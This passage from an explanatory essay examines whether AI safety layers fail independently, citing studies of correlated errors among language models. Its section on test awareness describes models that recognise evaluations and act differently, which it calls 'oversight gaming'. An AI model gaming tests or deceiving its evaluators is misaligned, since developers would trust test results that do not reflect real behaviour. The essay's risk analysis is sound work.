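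To calculate a joint probability, an analyst would need to know how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it. The analyst could then multiply these probabilities together for each condition and add up the results, as in the example with trapped and panicking divers. Dung and Mai estimate none of these probabilities, so their table can show where to look for dependence but not how much there is.

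Some of the conditions also don't vary by chance from one occasion to the next. If judging an AI's work turns out to be about as hard as doing it, that could be true for every developer at once. Every technique that relies on easy evaluation would then be weak everywhere, much as a design fault in one reactor channel would affect every power station with a copy of it. A figure of 1 in 10 for such a technique would mostly reflect doubt about whether evaluation is easy, rather than a prediction that nine systems out of ten will be safe.

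Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and present it as a demonstration that such comparisons are possible. They say neither list is complete. They judged all 49 entries themselves, so it would be useful to see whether other researchers would fill in the table the same way.

They also left out safety testing, monitoring and legal controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training methods. Overlap among the training methods therefore doesn't show that all of a developer's safeguards overlap, but it does suggest that an analyst needs a good argument before treating several training methods as separate layers.

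### Shared errors among language models

Dependence is easier to measure in AI systems that already exist. Researchers can give different language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the same thousands of test questions and see whether they make the same mistakes. This matters for safety when a company uses one model to check another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will miss them.

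*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, the score is 0.5, because 91 is halfway from 82 to 100. Both models would then be wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent, and each would miss 55 per cent of the questions the other missed. The paper's version of the measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each wrong answer.

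In a comparison of 130 models, grouped by accuracy and excluding pairs from the same developer, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 other models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for a large model from the Llama family. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

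Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in two sets of multiple-choice results. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Both chose the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

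Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using a checker from another company should therefore help a little, but much less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

The 60 per cent figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It cannot be used as a failure probability in the chain rule, which requires the chance that the second model is wrong given that the first is wrong.

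Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to testing layers of protection. Up to 20 firms ranked applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 had ranked people at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent of applicants, would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, some 60 times as many. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 good recruiters would have rejected them too. But whatever the reason the firms agreed, multiplying their rejection rates would have underestimated how many applicants were rejected by all of them.

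*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither has influenced the other, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what the researcher treats as independent. This is a good reason not to blame all the overlap on shared training data or similar designs. It doesn't justify simply multiplying the failure probabilities, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that varying difficulty is enough to make separately built programs fail together.

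Newer studies of forecasting also find large overlaps in models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the shared mistakes. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error even though none of them made a mistake.

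In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model made forecasts, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4

Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula's value never exceeds 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The ten copies together were right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

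It is less clear whether the overlap will keep growing as models improve. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, but they studied models that are now well behind the best, mostly on multiple-choice questions. However, in the experiments on AI-written programs described earlier, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less. An analyst would therefore need to measure the overlap for the particular models and task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns especially about companies that use closely related models to write, defend and test the same software, since one blind spot could affect all three jobs.

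### When a model suspects a test

Before releasing a model, developers usually run several tests of its behaviour. They might check whether it lies, helps with dangerous requests or tries to get around restrictions. All of these tests rely on the model behaving as it would in real use, so they aren't fully separate layers, even if they use different tasks and different people wrote them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently than they would in real use. A dangerous model could pass every test for this one reason.

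Suppose a developer has five tests, and each would miss a dangerous model 1 time in 10 if the model didn't recognise the test. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that a dangerous model recognises all the tests and behaves well throughout. Each test then misses a dangerous model 28 per cent of the time. Multiplying the five miss rates gives a 0.17 per cent chance that the model passes every test, but the real chance is just over 20 per cent, about 116 times as high. Adding ten more tests of the same kind would leave it at 20 per cent.

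This invented example assumes the worst, since a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2026) defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. In "oversight gaming", the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Only oversight gaming directly weakens the result. However, OpenAI can count metagaming only where the model writes the reasoning down, so its measurements would miss a model that suspected a test without mentioning it.

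Suspicion also distorts test results less if the model is just as suspicious in real use. A model that always thinks somebody may be checking might behave well everywhere. The results mislead developers when the model can tell testing from real use, as the airline pilots in Casner's experiments could when an emergency took the form familiar from training.

Other kinds of layer could still work after every behavioural test had failed. Cutting off a model's internet access limits what it can do whether or not it can distinguish tests from real use, provided the barrier holds. Examining the model's internal activity might reveal that it has classified a situation as a likely test, even if its written output doesn't mention this, though current methods are unreliable. An analyst could reasonably credit each of these layers separately, but would struggle to justify doing the same for five behavioural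 tests.

### What developers claim for layered protection

Layered protection, or defence in depth, is now standard advice in AI safety. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting it to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

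The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which together can block a hazard even though each has holes. It also gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which reduce infections more together than any one does alone.

These examples support the claim that several imperfect layers can be better than one, but they don't show that the layers are independent. Someone who refuses a vaccine, for example, may also be less likely to wear a mask. The report's discussion of defence in depth gives no estimate of how often AI safeguards fail together.

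It also notes that AI developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. Without a target like the one in a LOPA study, a developer can reasonably expect added layers to reduce the risk, but cannot say when there are enough.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour appears as models become more capable.

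OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies defence in depth from training to public release, with layers that include alignment training, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists the model's own refusals, automatic classifiers that flag dangerous use, and later detection of abuse as protections against cyberattacks. Neither document gives a probability that all the layers fail together.

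Leaving out a joint probability is defensible. With no record of catastrophic failures, it would rest on the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky criticised, and readers might take it for a measurement. Showing that another layer helps also takes much less evidence than showing how small the remaining risk is. A new layer lowers the risk if it catches even a few failures that the other layers miss and doesn't interfere with those layers.

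A developer who decides that a model is safe enough to release has made a judgement about the remaining risk, even without writing it down. Writing down the estimated probability that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, would let others see which assumption matters most. They could then ask, for example, why the developer expects monitoring to work against a model that has already deceived the people testing it.

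Developers can also measure some of the dependence directly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) scores all the safeguards on the same requests, because in real use every safeguard receives the same request. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a seven-layer defence against attempts to make a model give harmful answers. In all 15 pairs of layers that could be compared, the two layers failed together more often than they would by chance, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. If two layers each missed 10 per cent of cases, correlations in this range would mean that the second missed between 37 and 78 per cent of the cases the first missed.

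Almost all of this association disappeared when the researchers compared cases of similar difficulty. A developer could therefore estimate the joint failure rate by multiplying the layers' failure rates within each level of difficulty and then averaging across levels, provided the test cases matched those in real use. But an adversary looks for cases where the layers fail together, so a rate measured on ordinary requests would underestimate the rate under deliberate attack.
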